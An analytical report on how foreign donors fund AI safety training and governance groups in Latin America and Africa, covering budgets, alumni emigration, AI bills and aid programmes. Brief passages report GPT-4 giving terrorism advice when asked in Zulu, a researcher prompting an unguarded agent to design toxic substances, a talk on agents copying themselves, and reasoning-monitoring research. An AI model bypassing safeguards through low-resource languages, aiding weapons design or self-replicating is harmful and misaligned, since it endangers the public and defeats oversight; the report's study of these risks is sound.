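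BAISH also lists seven pieces of work from 2025 by people connected to the hub: three hackathon projects, two preprints, a workshop paper and a master's thesis. One preprint is about how well people can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. One hackathon project, which won first place, was about finding ways around a proposed moratorium on superintelligent AI. This is a good record for a group without full-time staff, but hackathon projects rarely become long research programmes unless somebody has time to continue them.

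BAISH has received $60,500: $27,000 from grantmaking.ai, $15,000 from BlueDot, $12,500 from Coefficient Giving and $6,000 from Kairos. It says its funding so far covers only everyday costs and, by contract, cannot be spent on salaries. Sixteen volunteers run the hub, and its directors have donated their own money to pay a part-time operations lead and some community managers. In the appeal, BAISH asked for $27,000 to employ the equivalent of one and a half senior people for six months, or $45,000 to also employ a governance lead.

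These terms make the hub's grants suitable for courses and events, but not for permanent posts. Its planned governance work, which depends on new money for salaries, would include a think tank to advise Argentine politicians. Of the hub's plans, the think tank is the most relevant to Argentina's own governance capacity. The donors may have had good reasons for the restriction, since a small one-off grant is a poor basis for hiring anyone, but the hub can never hire if it receives only such grants.

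Organisers elsewhere still see BAISH as the model to follow. In *Running the Bogota Hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, an organiser in Colombia hopes to build a similar self-sustaining local pipeline that moves talented people into AI safety careers, though BAISH itself is not yet financially self-sustaining.

### Where the trainees went

In a 2023 account, Araujo described recently meeting a few people from low- and middle-income countries who found the arguments for AI safety convincing, emigrated to train on fellowships, and ended up doing capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful. His evidence is anecdotal. He gave no number and noted that the line between safety and capabilities work is often unclear, but the cases made him take the possible harm from field-building more seriously. The home country's loss is much the same whichever kind of research they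 do abroad.

BAISH says that it helped at least five members, including directors, into full-time AI safety roles. The employers it names are Equistamp, 80,000 Hours and Apart Research, none of which is Argentine. Another 20 members joined outside fellowships and training programmes. Some AI safety organisations hire remotely, so people who take jobs with foreign employers do not always leave Buenos Aires, but they spend their working hours on a foreign organisation's priorities.

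The founders' careers have followed a similar path. Araujo became a research manager at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, one of Open Philanthropy's large American grantees. Latin Americans in such posts can explain their region to the people writing policy in Washington or London, which may be more useful than staying home where there is no local post. One person who had studied the options for Chileans entering AI safety thought most of the best options were in the United States, China, Britain or the European Union. People who agree will see emigration as a sign that the training worked.

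### How much money reached the region

A Brazilian researcher who mapped Latin America's work on catastrophic AI risk in 2026 estimated that Coefficient had given roughly $800,000 to build safety capacity there, over a handful of grants. That equals 0.2% of the $400 million it gave to AI safety worldwide in 2025, although the Latin American grants were spread over several years. The estimate looks too low, because the two Condor grants alone come to $953,662, and the Argentine scholarships bring the total to about $1.03 million.

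| Comparison | Latin America | Coefficient's AI safety giving | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher's multi-year estimate against 2025 alone | $800,000 | $400 million | 0.2% |
| Three identified grants against 2023–2025 | $1.03 million | $565 million | 0.18% |
| The identified grant for 2025 against 2025 | $77,000 | $400 million | 0.02% |

The middle row is probably the fairest. Its $565 million is the sum of about $46 million for 2023 and the commitments of $168 million and $351 million that Coefficient reported for 2024 and 2025. These figures use slightly different definitions, and Condor spent some of its money in South Africa, so the share is only approximate. The bottom row may omit small or unpublished grants. Even so, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts 226 published grants from Coefficient in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million, more than 20 times the Argentine average.

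The researcher found no safety-specific funding at the main public science agencies of Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico, although all of them pay for AI research. A safety group in the region may therefore get most of its income from a grant that is a tiny part of the funder's budget. The researcher also found no university laboratory for technical alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. That finding needs some qualification, because BAISH describes one of its sister projects, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Research, as an AI safety research organisation at the University of Buenos Aires. However, the researcher was looking for faculty posts and computing power, and a project can be affiliated with a university without having either.

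The region does better under the broad definition of AI safety. Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil built MiJaBench, a test in Portuguese and English that measures how models respond to hostile requests about different minority groups. They found that a model's refusal rate can vary sharply by group. A Brazilian regulator could use such a test now. Larger sums have gone to LatamGPT, a language model coordinated by a Chilean centre and backed by the development bank CAF and Amazon's cloud business. Its main purpose is to represent the region's languages and reduce dependence on foreign models, so safety donors are not the main outside influence on Latin American AI.

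### Who shaped the region's AI laws

Safety donors do not appear to have set the region's political agenda, since its AI laws mostly do not reflect their concern with catastrophic risk. The main bills in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico, along with Peru's law and its 2025 regulation, take the European Union's AI Act as their model. They sort AI systems by risk, ban some uses, and require transparency. Exame's *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial (PL 2338)* (2026) also describes the risk levels in Brazil's bill as similar to Europe's.

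None of these texts sets a threshold for the computing power used to train a model or addresses the loss of human control over AI. Brazil's bill comes closest to the donors' concerns, with rules on general-purpose models, systemic risk and the reporting of serious incidents. It also bans autonomous weapons, as Peru's law does.

EU institutions wrote the European law at public expense, without money from safety philanthropy. Safety groups did lobby in Brussels, so some of their ideas may have reached Brasília indirectly, especially in the rules on general-purpose models. But the main outside influence on these bills was the example of a large foreign market rather than grant funding.

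This counts against the strongest form of the agenda-setting claim, in which donors steer national policy. The evidence is fairly weak, because the donors funded students, few of whom had time to reach a ministry before these bills appeared. It also doesn't show whether donors influenced the funded groups themselves. Araujo wrote that Condor Camp, which had covered several catastrophic risks, was concentrating more on AI by mid-2023. Funders were moving in the same direction, but so were many others after ChatGPT's release, so donors may not have caused the change.

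Brazil's bill, PL 2338/2023, would place stricter requirements on riskier systems, entitle people to an explanation of automated decisions, and make a public authority responsible for enforcement (TNOnline, *Câmara vai votar a IA, diz Motta*). The Senate approved it in 2024, but it then stalled in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, because deputies could not agree on parts of the Senate's text (Diário do Nordeste, *Projetos sobre IA ganham força no Congresso*).

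On 28 May 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said he expected a special committee to present its report on 9 June and hoped for progress in the full Chamber by the end of June. On 9 June he postponed the vote until the Chamber could reach an agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The bill was still stalled at the end of August, when Diniz and Garcia Redondo (2026), in *Regular a inteligência artificial sem sufocar o futuro*, compared it with a rival bill, PL 762/2026, which concentrates on sectors where people could lose their lives, rights or essential services because of a mistake.

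More trained specialists would probably not have ended this delay. The committee had held public hearings with experts, and the deputy drafting its report had travelled abroad to study other countries' rules. Ending the delay required a political agreement between the two houses, which a foreign donor cannot supply.

PL 2338 would not create an AI safety institute. Two Brazilian policy organisations, CEBRI and ITS Rio, have proposed an "AI Safety and Opportunities Institute", which would give technical advice but have no power to regulate. They designed it for a country that mostly uses advanced AI developed elsewhere. It has no legal mandate or budget yet. The Brazilian government announced at the 2025 AI summit in Paris that it would build an institute focused on environmental applications, but it had not opened one by mid-2026. Even a dozen permanent posts at such an institute would give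 graduates of programmes like Condor Camp a public employer in Brazil, which the training grants could not provide.

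## Kenya and South Africa: research groups and their funders' priorities

Foreign donors in Latin America mostly paid for teaching, which makes it hard to tell whether they changed what local groups worked on. This is easier to test in Kenya and South Africa, because groups there have published the topics they want to research. The ILINA Program in Nairobi and AI Safety South Africa (AISSA) in Cape Town have both received money from Open Philanthropy. The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, at the University of Cape Town (UCT), relies on the Canadian and British governments. If funders shape local agendas, the Hub's topics should differ from those of the other two groups. The topics do differ, but funders' influence is only one possible reason.

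### The ILINA Program

ILINA trains African students and recent graduates to do research on AI safety. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, studied law in Nairobi and at Harvard and is now a PhD student at Cambridge, according to *Cecil Abungu*, a profile by the legal research institute LawAI. Open Philanthropy recommended $294,000 for Abungu to run a fellowship for students and recent graduates from English-speaking Africa. The fellowship covered effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. The grant was part of Open Philanthropy's work to build a community of people concerned with global catastrophic risks.

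By early 2024 the ILINA Program had run a seminar and a fellowship for two years. That year's seminar lasted 12 weeks and could be taken in Nairobi or online. Fellows then worked with a mentor on a research project for about three months, at least 20 hours a week, and received $3,500. The 2026 stipend was $5,000 for a project of about four months, according to the listing *Junior Research Fellowship*. By a rough calculation, fellows earned about $15 per hour of project work in both years.

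ILINA has also sought money on Manifund to raise the stipend to $12,000, in line with other fellowships on existential risk. At one point the appeal was $79,950 short of its goal. The comparison suggests that ILINA sees itself as competing for people against programmes abroad as well as employers in Nairobi.

Most of ILINA's best-known work has appeared through foreign institutions. Abungu and a former ILINA fellow, Marie Victoire Iradukunda, were lead authors on a paper about advanced AI for a Canadian think tank. Grace Chege, a junior research scholar, spoke on the panel *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) at Brookings, a Washington think tank. ILINA also publishes on its own website, where Chege assessed the African Union's AI strategy in 2024. ILINA's total number of staff is unclear.

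### AI Safety South Africa

AISSA runs courses, a research fellowship and a small research team. Leo Hyams founded it and is its executive director. Its strategic director, Benjamin Sturgeon, previously received four months' salary from the Long-Term Future Fund for research and field-building in South Africa (Longterm Wiki, 2026).

In a 2025 appeal on Manifund, AISSA listed $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for general support and $134,000 from Britain's AI Security Institute for research on evaluating AI systems. For its new fellowship, it had $30,000 from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and a conditional pledge of $100,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation between AI systems and between AI and people. Including the pledge, the total was $381,000, of which about 69% was for specific projects.

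The fellowship brought researchers to Cape Town for three months in early 2026. AISSA budgeted about $20,500 per fellow, with 46% going to the stipend, 10% to accommodation and 9% to research managers' salaries. The stipend, about $9,400, was almost twice what ILINA paid for a longer but part-time project. The appeal listed an operations team of three, including Hyams, in addition to Sturgeon and the outside advisers.

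More than 1,000 people applied for the fellowship, and ten took part. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that they came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. Six of those eight countries are outside Africa, so at most four of the ten fellows were from African countries. At the planned rate, ten places would cost about $205,000, so AISSA probably raised about $75,000 beyond the first two contributions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later joined as a funder.

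AISSA deliberately recruited fellows from other countries. It wanted to give Africans a way into AI safety research, but also to make Cape Town a global hub, with lower costs than Britain or the United States and fewer visa problems for some researchers. The fellows' projects included a tool for testing whether AI agents can represent people's views in a group discussion, and a test of whether agents share private information at appropriate times. The programme gave a South African organisation experience in managing research, even if most of the fellows were visitors.

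### The African Hub

The Hub opened on 28 September 2025, according to TechAfrica News' *University of Cape Town Launches Landmark African Hub for AI Safety* (2025). Jonathan Shock of UCT leads it with Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation with 13 staff. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) fund the Hub through an aid programme called AI for Development (AI4D). IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* describes the Hub as the programme's twelfth African laboratory and its first for policy and governance. The grant covers several years, but its size is unclear.

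The Hub plans to teach AI safety within UCT's honours degrees, run workshops on red-teaming (attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses) and train African policymakers in AI diplomacy. UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists research places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one PhD student. Because these places are part of a public university, the teaching is more likely to outlast the grant than a stand-alone fellowship would be.

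The Hub's main research so far is on how AI harms women and girls, for example through fake sexual images. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* describes "learning circles" in which community organisations help classify and record such harms. The Hub also plans simple tools for detecting disinformation in African languages and more computing capacity for researchers, according to the UCT AI Initiative's *Research & Innovation Focus*.

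Adams's organisation has backers besides the two governments, including the Gates Foundation, Google and Meta, so it depends less on any one of them. But its project with Google included training for African data-protection authorities, some of which may have to investigate Google.

The three groups overlap, so they are not independent cases. Shock is listed among the UCT participants in AISSA's fellowship. Tech Policy Press's *Gathoni Ireri* profiles a researcher who works for both ILINA and the UCT initiative that runs the Hub. The British government funds both Cape Town groups through different bodies.

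### An African agenda and the 26.8% figure

Shortly before the Hub opened, 25 researchers published a white paper on what AI safety should mean for Africa. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, define the field broadly, from biased systems and job losses to existential risks. They propose five steps:

- base AI policy on human rights, especially those of the most vulnerable
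- establish an African AI safety institute
- teach the public about AI
- build an early-warning system for AI-driven threats, with tests in more than 25 African languages
- hold a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security.

Abungu and Shock helped write the agenda, as did Matthew Smith, an employee of the Hub's funder, IDRC. The Hub now pursues part of that agenda. Smith was only one of 25 authors, though, and his role in choosing the topics is unknown.

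The paper reports that only 11 of the 41 African states assessed (26.8%) showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The figure comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which Adams's organisation produces with IDRC and FCDO money. A country counted if researchers found a relevant government framework, a government action or an initiative by a non-state group. Only Kenya, which also belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, had all three.

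This is a low bar, since one charity's project could qualify a country whose government had done nothing. The evidence is also dated. It covers November 2021 to November 2023, which leaves out South Africa's 2024 draft AI policy framework and the Hub. The organisation planned a second edition of the index for July 2026. Until newer results replace it, the 26.8% is best read as a measure of activity in 2023, not of governance capacity today.

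The figure also leaves out some useful legal powers. Segun and colleagues count 36 African countries with data-protection laws and 39 with cybersecurity or cybercrime laws. A regulator could use these laws against some harmful AI systems without waiting for an AI law, although Segun and colleagues warn that enforcement of data-protection laws is often weak.

### Comparing topics with funders' priorities

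The ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* lists its research areas for 2026. The next table lists them beside the risks and proposals in the white paper. The last column is a judgement about which funders' stated priorities fit best. Open Philanthropy's grant to Abungu was about global catastrophic risk, while IDRC emphasises democratic resilience, peace, inclusive development and harm to marginalised communities.

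| Topic | ILINA's 2026 list | White paper | Closest funder priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy for African governments | Yes | Yes | IDRC and FCDO |
| Manipulation of public opinion | Yes | Yes | IDRC and FCDO |
| Surveillance and censorship | Yes | Yes | IDRC and FCDO |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Yes | No | Open Philanthropy |
| Control of AI agents | Yes | Only in passing | Open Philanthropy |
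| Whistleblowers and legal liability | Yes | No | Open Philanthropy, for catastrophic harms |
| Job loss | No | Yes | IDRC and FCDO |
| AI-related abuse of women and girls | No | Yes | IDRC and FCDO |
| Bias and unreliable systems | No | Yes | IDRC and FCDO |
| Military use of AI | No | Yes | IDRC and FCDO |
| Environmental damage | No | Yes | No close match |

The topics found only in ILINA's list fit Open Philanthropy's priorities, and most of those found only in the white paper fit the two governments' priorities, as one would expect if funders set the agenda. The shared topics fit this pattern less well. ILINA invites projects on persuasion, surveillance and misuse in healthcare, although surveillance and election manipulation were not among Open Philanthropy's main concerns.

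The overlap is smaller than it appears in the table, because the same topic can lead to different research. ILINA wants African policy projects to serve "AI safety objectives", and its work on threats focuses on harms that would not occur without frontier AI (the most advanced systems). A cheap camera system that helps police follow opposition activists might fall outside that focus, though it could fit ILINA's separate work on misuse. The white paper covers such systems directly.

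ILINA's topics have also changed. In 2024 it invited work on animal welfare, pandemics and AI. The ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* lists governance questions that are almost entirely about catastrophic or existential risks from advanced AI. One is how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risk, which assumes they should be. The 2026 list is broader and has more on African conditions.

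The narrowing of ILINA's list in 2025, like Condor Camp's earlier shift towards AI, is consistent with both donor influence and the general rise of interest in AI. The broadening in 2026 is harder to explain by the influence of Open Philanthropy, which had not adopted election manipulation or surveillance as a main cause. Three annual lists are too few to show whether donors influenced the choice of subjects, and ILINA's fellows may have worked on subjects that were not listed.

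A match between a group's research and its funders' priorities does not prove influence, since donors may have chosen groups that already agreed with them. Abungu is affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and a donor who wanted someone to teach young Africans about catastrophic risk would naturally choose a person like him. IDRC and FCDO had supported the Global Index before they funded the Hub, so they knew that Adams's organisation approached AI through human rights. ILINA's and the Hub's early proposals, including any ideas they dropped before applying, would help show whether donors influenced the groups' priorities or chose groups that already shared their own.

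AISSA's fellowship is the clearest case of a funder setting research topics. The Cooperative AI Foundation provided the research direction, and one of AISSA's stated aims was to channel people into areas the foundation had identified. These included safety when many AI systems interact, and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over more decisions. A "wildcard" track allowed other topics, but only if a funder wanted to support them.

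AI Safety South Africa (AISSA) may well have wanted to do this work anyway. It entered the partnership openly, and applicants knew the topics in advance. *Community Update & Lightning Talks*, the programme for an AISSA event at the end of 2025, is one small sign of different local interests. The three talks by community members were on changing a language model's behaviour, testing whether AI agents can copy themselves, and what South Africa should borrow from the European Union's AI Act. None was on cooperative AI. Three talks are weak evidence, but they suggest that a fellowship designed by AISSA's own members might have covered other subjects.

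AISSA also hoped the fellowship would inform the Hub's research and help shape an African agenda for AI safety. If that happened, a foundation's priorities could spread to a group it did not fund. The Hub's work on gendered harms shows little sign of such influence so far, although the fellowship ended only in April 2026.

### Frontier risks and present harms

The disagreement over topics is partly about whether AI safety should start with future systems or with harms that Africans already face. Segun and colleagues fear that powerful governments' interest in the technical side of AI safety will lead global rules to neglect its social and economic effects. Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, helped write the white paper. He made a similar point at a September 2025 webinar, saying that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some", as reported in the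 organisation's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety*.

The white paper gives several examples. Police in Uganda said facial recognition cameras had helped them track down more than 836 suspects, and activists there feared the government would use the cameras against its opponents. During Ghana's last presidential election campaign, a self-described youth organisation used ChatGPT to write comments meant to influence voters, and OpenAI banned its accounts. The telecoms company MTN introduced a chatbot for customer queries, which affected the number of call-centre jobs. Kenya and Ghana have both tried to attract call-centre work from abroad, so automation threatens an export industry there as well as individual jobs.

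The evidence is weaker for the paper's claim that AI-altered audio and social media bots worsened ethnic tension during Kenya's 2022 election. Its cited source is a BBC article, published a month before the vote, about false claims over academic qualifications. The Ghanaian example is more convincing because OpenAI could observe the accounts directly, but it doesn't show that the comments changed any votes.

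*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) argues that this focus on today's systems is too narrow. It discusses systems that can do economically valuable tasks at least as well as people, and argues that they could do particular damage in poorer countries through economic decline, deadlier armed conflict, lasting authoritarian rule, mass manipulation, cultural subordination and loss of human control over AI.

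Their economic argument is that AI could undercut the many poorer countries that compete by offering cheap labour. It would first replace online work such as IT services and telemarketing, which companies in rich countries have often moved abroad. Those companies could then bring the work home and automate it. Robots might later do the same to manufacturing. Poorer countries would lose export income, while most of the profits would go to the countries that own the AI systems. If this is right, a Kenyan government that waits until AI has replaced most call-centre workers will have less money to respond with.

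Only the last of the six reasons, loss of control, is mainly about AI that acts against human wishes. The authors accept that it could lead to human extinction. The other five are larger versions of existing harms, most of which the white paper discusses. Under a heading on militarisation and "loss of control", the white paper gives examples involving drones, mercenaries and terrorists, not AI systems escaping their developers. The two sides therefore disagree less about which harms matter than about when to act and whose systems to worry about.

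The authors' backgrounds are a reason for a little caution. At the time of the paper, one worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a large Open Philanthropy grantee, and Iradukunda was a fellow with Harvard's AI safety student group. But the economic argument does not depend on any donor's view of extinction risk, and economists outside AI safety have made similar arguments about trade and automation.

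People outside these groups also worry about catastrophic misuse. At the same webinar as Timcke, Darlington Akogo of the health technology company minoHealth AI described prompting an AI agent without safety guardrails to design toxic substances. He warned that governments should not wait for someone to misuse such a system. A design is still some way from a working weapon, but Akogo's experiment shows that an African researcher can reach this concern through his own work.

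Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) argue in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* that African leaders have paid more attention to bias than to other AI risks. They say that many governments give all of AI safety a lower priority than using AI for economic growth. If so, frontier risks have not drawn attention away from present harms in African ministries, because neither has received much. The paper recommends a regional task force that would build on existing groups, including ILINA. Abungu coordinates ILINA, so he has an interest in that recommendation, though the case for a shared task force does not depend on that interest.

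Crowding out is also unlikely to happen mainly through money. Open Philanthropy would probably not have spent ILINA's $294,000 on call-centre workers, and the Canadian and British aid that pays for the Hub comes from different budgets. Skilled people are scarcer than money. A young lawyer who spends four months on AI agents cannot spend those months on police cameras, and one researcher works for both ILINA and the UCT initiative, which shows that the groups draw on the same small pool. The training may still be useful for both current and future risks. Knowledge of liability law and whistleblower protection, for instance, would help a Kenyan regulator deal with a faulty hospital system as well as a more dangerous future one.

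Wiaterek and colleagues note that GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when users asked in Zulu, because safeguards tend to be weaker in languages with little training data. Testing models in African languages would address both a present inequality and a serious misuse risk. This testing requires people who speak the languages, which gives groups in Nairobi and Cape Town an advantage over those in Berkeley.

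### What the groups count as success

In its Manifund appeal, ILINA says it has helped talented Africans to work on existential risk from AI, join leading fellowships and get jobs at leading AI governance organisations. In its 2024 announcement, it named three programmes that alumni had joined: the Centre for the Governance of AI's research fellowship, the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City and a training programme on animal advocacy in Africa. ILINA gave no totals in either place, so readers cannot tell what share of its fellows reached such positions.

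AISSA uses a similar measure. It credits Hyams with helping at least ten people make major career moves into AI safety, including a software engineer at BlueDot and a MATS fellow. It also lists two courses with more than 100 participants each, a workshop paper at NeurIPS (a leading machine-learning conference), and four paid research tasks, or "bounties", completed for Britain's AI Security Institute. BlueDot, MATS and the institute are all British or American, so although some of the work may have stayed in Cape Town, the main employers and customers were abroad.

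The Hub's targets are closer to governance capacity. UCT AI Initiative's *Impact & Outcomes* lists them as at least six publications, training for more than 20 researchers from at least seven countries, and "tangible influence" on policy in two or more African countries. The last target would be the most valuable and the hardest to verify. Verifying it would take stronger evidence than attendance at a Hub workshop, such as a law or a new testing unit that officials publicly credited to the Hub's advice.

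None of the three groups appears to publish where its alumni live. ILINA names the programmes its alumni joined but not the countries, and some of the employers AISSA names hire remotely, so alumni may not live where those employers are based. Biographies give a few locations. Iradukunda was studying at Harvard in late 2024, while her co-author Raqda Sayidali was at Strathmore University in Nairobi and still worked with ILINA. An annual count of alumni by country and employer would take little work to produce. Without one, it is unclear from ILINA's placement record whether Kenya has gained specialists or mainly supplied them to organisations elsewhere.

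## Foreign aid and Africa's national AI strategies

Foreign governments have put far more money into African AI than safety philanthropists have. One large, well-documented example is AI4D, the British and Canadian aid programme that funds the African Hub in Cape Town. Its current phase has a budget of £63.6 million over five years from 2024, with £53 million from Britain's FCDO and the rest from Canada's IDRC. They spent about £7.5 million in the first year, more than 20 times the $411,000 that Open Philanthropy gave in two grants to the ILINA Program and AI Safety South Africa. Much of AI4D's money pays for applications such as health chatbots and data on crop diseases, so the gap in spending on governance alone must be smaller. But AI4D also aims to change national policies, which makes it a more direct test of foreign influence than a fellowship or a student camp.

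The programme began in 2020 as a five-year, CAD20 million partnership between IDRC and Sweden's aid agency. According to IDRC's *Artificial intelligence development*, that first phase funded three policy research hubs, three university laboratories and nearly 100 local innovations. Britain announced its support at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, but the programme uses the broad meaning of AI safety, with an emphasis on human rights and inequality.

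### From research grant to national policy

AI4D reaches policymakers through the local researchers it funds. A university laboratory or policy institute uses its grant to publish studies and hold events for officials, some of whom take part in the research. The officials get to know the researchers and start asking them for advice. When a ministry writes a national AI strategy, it invites some of these researchers to join a committee or comment on a draft.

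FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025), an annual review of the programme's first year, gives a target and a result for most of these steps.

| Measure | Target | Result by March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instances of policymakers taking part in research | 20 | 66 |
| Publications for policymakers | 9 | 13 |
| Engagements with senior policymakers | 22 | 22 |
| Events supported | 10 | 27 |
| Instances of others seeking African institutions' expertise | 20 | 67 |
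| New policies or regulations informed by AI4D evidence | 11 | 11 |

AI4D funds the Responsible AI Lab at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana, and the lab's head contributed to the country's AI strategy. FCDO's office in Ghana is now paying separately for more of the lab's policy work, and the French embassy has given the lab €1.03 million. In Senegal, AI4D's partner is Niyel, an advocacy firm that advises governments in several French-speaking countries. The African Union's development agency also receives AI4D money and has held high-level meetings and assessed individual countries' needs.

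This is a sensible way to build governance capacity. A ministry with no AI specialists can call a professor in the same city, who will probably still be there when the grant ends. It also gives the funder less control than sending its own consultants would. Its weakness is that few people are available. FCDO lists the risk that a large influx of money could overwhelm the relatively few African institutions able to use it, and IDRC has considered routing some through larger intermediaries. That would spare small institutions some paperwork, but it would add another organisation between them and the donor.

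The funders do set some conditions. Calls for proposals at AI4D's Latin American health hub required every project to build gender equality into its design. FCDO found that researchers were most interested in training on gender and disability when it had direct technical relevance to their work, which suggests that their priorities differed somewhat from the funders'. This is a mild and often useful form of agenda-setting, since health chatbots should work well for women. Canada's research security rules could be more restrictive. IDRC was checking how many researchers in the Indo-Pacific had ties to institutions on a Canadian government list, because it might be unable to fund them.

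Grantees told FCDO that the programme's direction had not changed in any major way after FCDO joined. They may not have been fully candid with their funder, but IDRC had already spent four years building the network, so FCDO may have wanted to change little.

### The claim about six strategies

FCDO reports that in one year AI4D grantees helped draft the national AI strategies of Senegal, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda and South Africa, as well as the African Union's continental strategy. If their contributions were substantial, that is a lot of influence for £7.5 million.

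The wording of the claim varies within the review, which states in different places that grantees "were consulted" during drafting, contributed to it, and played a significant role in it. These claims differ in strength, because a ministry can consult people without taking their advice. FCDO identifies the person who contributed only in Ghana's case, and it doesn't show a passage in any of the six strategies that changed because of a grantee's advice. Comparing successive drafts could show whether any did.

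The strategies' dates raise further doubts. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, which drew on a March 2026 workshop with officials from 12 African countries, lists Uganda and South Africa as still developing their strategies in April 2026. It dates those of Ghana and Senegal to 2023, before the year FCDO was reviewing. That leaves Kenya and Nigeria, whose strategies both date from 2025, and the African Union, which adopted its strategy in 2024. The OECD's list does contain errors, with Zimbabwe appearing twice among the adopters and Lesotho appearing both as an adopter and as still developing its strategy. Grantees could also have helped with unfinished drafts or later revisions, but "six national strategies" is still a generous description.

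FCDO's own programme lead and programme manager led the review of AI4D, and the head of their team's portfolio checked it. They gave AI4D an A+ overall and an A++ for policy influence. Several results were more than double their targets, which could mean that grantees did very well or that the targets were low. FCDO's staff recommended more realistic targets. They had also reclassified the number of policies informed by AI4D evidence from an outcome to an output, so it counted towards the first year's score. FCDO had set no first-year milestones for outcomes.

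FCDO credits the programme with 12 established laboratories in 11 countries, but two of them, in Nigeria and Ethiopia, were "soon to be established". Grantees published two peer-reviewed papers in the year, and IDRC had not yet assessed the quality of any of the research. This is normal for a new programme because papers take time, but that year's policy advice must have rested mostly on work from the first phase or on the researchers' general knowledge.

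In early 2024, IDRC commissioned an outside evaluation of the first phase from Genesis Analytics, a consultancy, but the full report does not appear to be public. In FCDO's summary, the evaluators praised AI4D as an early investor in African AI and a champion of ethics. They also thought it should connect its grantees better with companies, governments and each other, and that its innovation networks should do more research. Genesis has since worked with the programme again, on AI4D's *Learning Agenda on the socio-economic and political impacts of AI in Africa*. Such repeat business is common among evaluators and doesn't discredit the findings, but it is a reason to want the full report and not only the client's summary.

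### An index that the programme also funds

AI4D measures its success in policy mainly by how many African and Asian countries improve their score on the Global Index on Responsible AI, which is also the source of the 26.8% figure on African AI safety activity. The Global Center on AI Governance produces the index with AI4D money, and AI4D's *Global Index on Responsible AI* presents the second edition as one of the programme's own projects.

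The centre that produces the index also runs the African Observatory on Responsible AI with AI4D money, and FCDO expects the Observatory's policy work to help raise countries' scores. AI4D therefore pays one organisation both to help governments improve and to grade them. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) states that the centre also led assessments for UNESCO of how ready nine countries, including Kenya and South Africa, were for ethical AI.

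None of this shows that anyone has inflated a score. More than 150 researchers around the world collected and checked the evidence for the second edition, and the Global Center on AI Governance planned to release all of it as open data, so that anyone could recheck a country's result. An index also needs funding. But a funder that wants to know whether its programme works should probably not rely on a measure produced by one of the programme's main grantees.

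A more practical problem with comparing the two editions is that the centre revised its measurement framework between them, so a country's score could rise or fall without any change in its policies. Many countries would have improved even without AI4D.

In the second edition, published in 2026, Nigeria rose from 80th to 38th in the world with a score of 45.93 out of 100, according to TechCabal's *Nigeria becomes Africa’s highest-ranked country for Responsible AI*. Africa remained the lowest-scoring region, averaging 21.79 against a global average of 35, according to Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns*. Only six of 39 African countries scored above the global average. Financial Nigeria lists them as Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya, Ghana, Benin and Morocco.

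Three of these six, Nigeria, Kenya and Ghana, are also among the six countries whose strategies AI4D claims to have helped draft. If all of AI4D's six were in the survey, half of them beat the global average, compared with three of the other 33 African countries. This difference may not be due to the programme, because AI4D chooses countries with capable universities and interested ministries, which would be likely to score well anyway. Egypt and Morocco beat the average without an AI4D laboratory, while Senegal and South Africa, where FCDO reports deep engagement with policymakers, did not. A fairer test would compare changes in score between AI4D countries and similar countries where it does not operate, using only the indicators that stayed the same.

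### Kenya's strategy for 2025–2030

Kenya published its *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* in March 2025. The European Union and Germany's development ministry paid for its production through GIZ, the German government's development agency. In the strategy, the ICT ministry also thanks IDRC and FCDO. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, an international network, managed the project and supplied three of its seven technical experts. The lead consultant was a professor at the University of Nairobi.

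Foreign organisations had seats on the committees as well. GIZ supplied four of the working group's 24 listed members, one more than the ICT ministry did. Microsoft and the Tony Blair Institute had one each. On the smaller steering committee, seven of the eight members were from the ministry, and the eighth represented FAIR Forward, a German AI programme that GIZ runs.

The working group's membership doesn't show who made which decisions. Participants in the first workshops elected the group, and most of its members came from Kenyan companies, law firms, research groups and public bodies. The drafting team also ran interviews, focus groups, an online survey and town hall meetings at innovation hubs around the country. The ministry takes sole responsibility for the text.

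Some of the strategy's contents are also hard to attribute to foreign donors. It calls for a national factory to make AI chips within five years, three new data centres, preference for Kenyan AI products in government purchasing, and stronger requirements to keep data in the country. GIZ and Microsoft seem unlikely to have pressed for most of these, which look like the ambitions of a government that wants an AI industry. The plans for open training data, local-language chatbots and the inclusion of women and disabled people are closer to the donors' interests, but Kenyans have their own reasons to want them. The foreign partners probably had more influence over whether a strategy appeared in 2025 and how it was written than over what Kenya wanted from AI.

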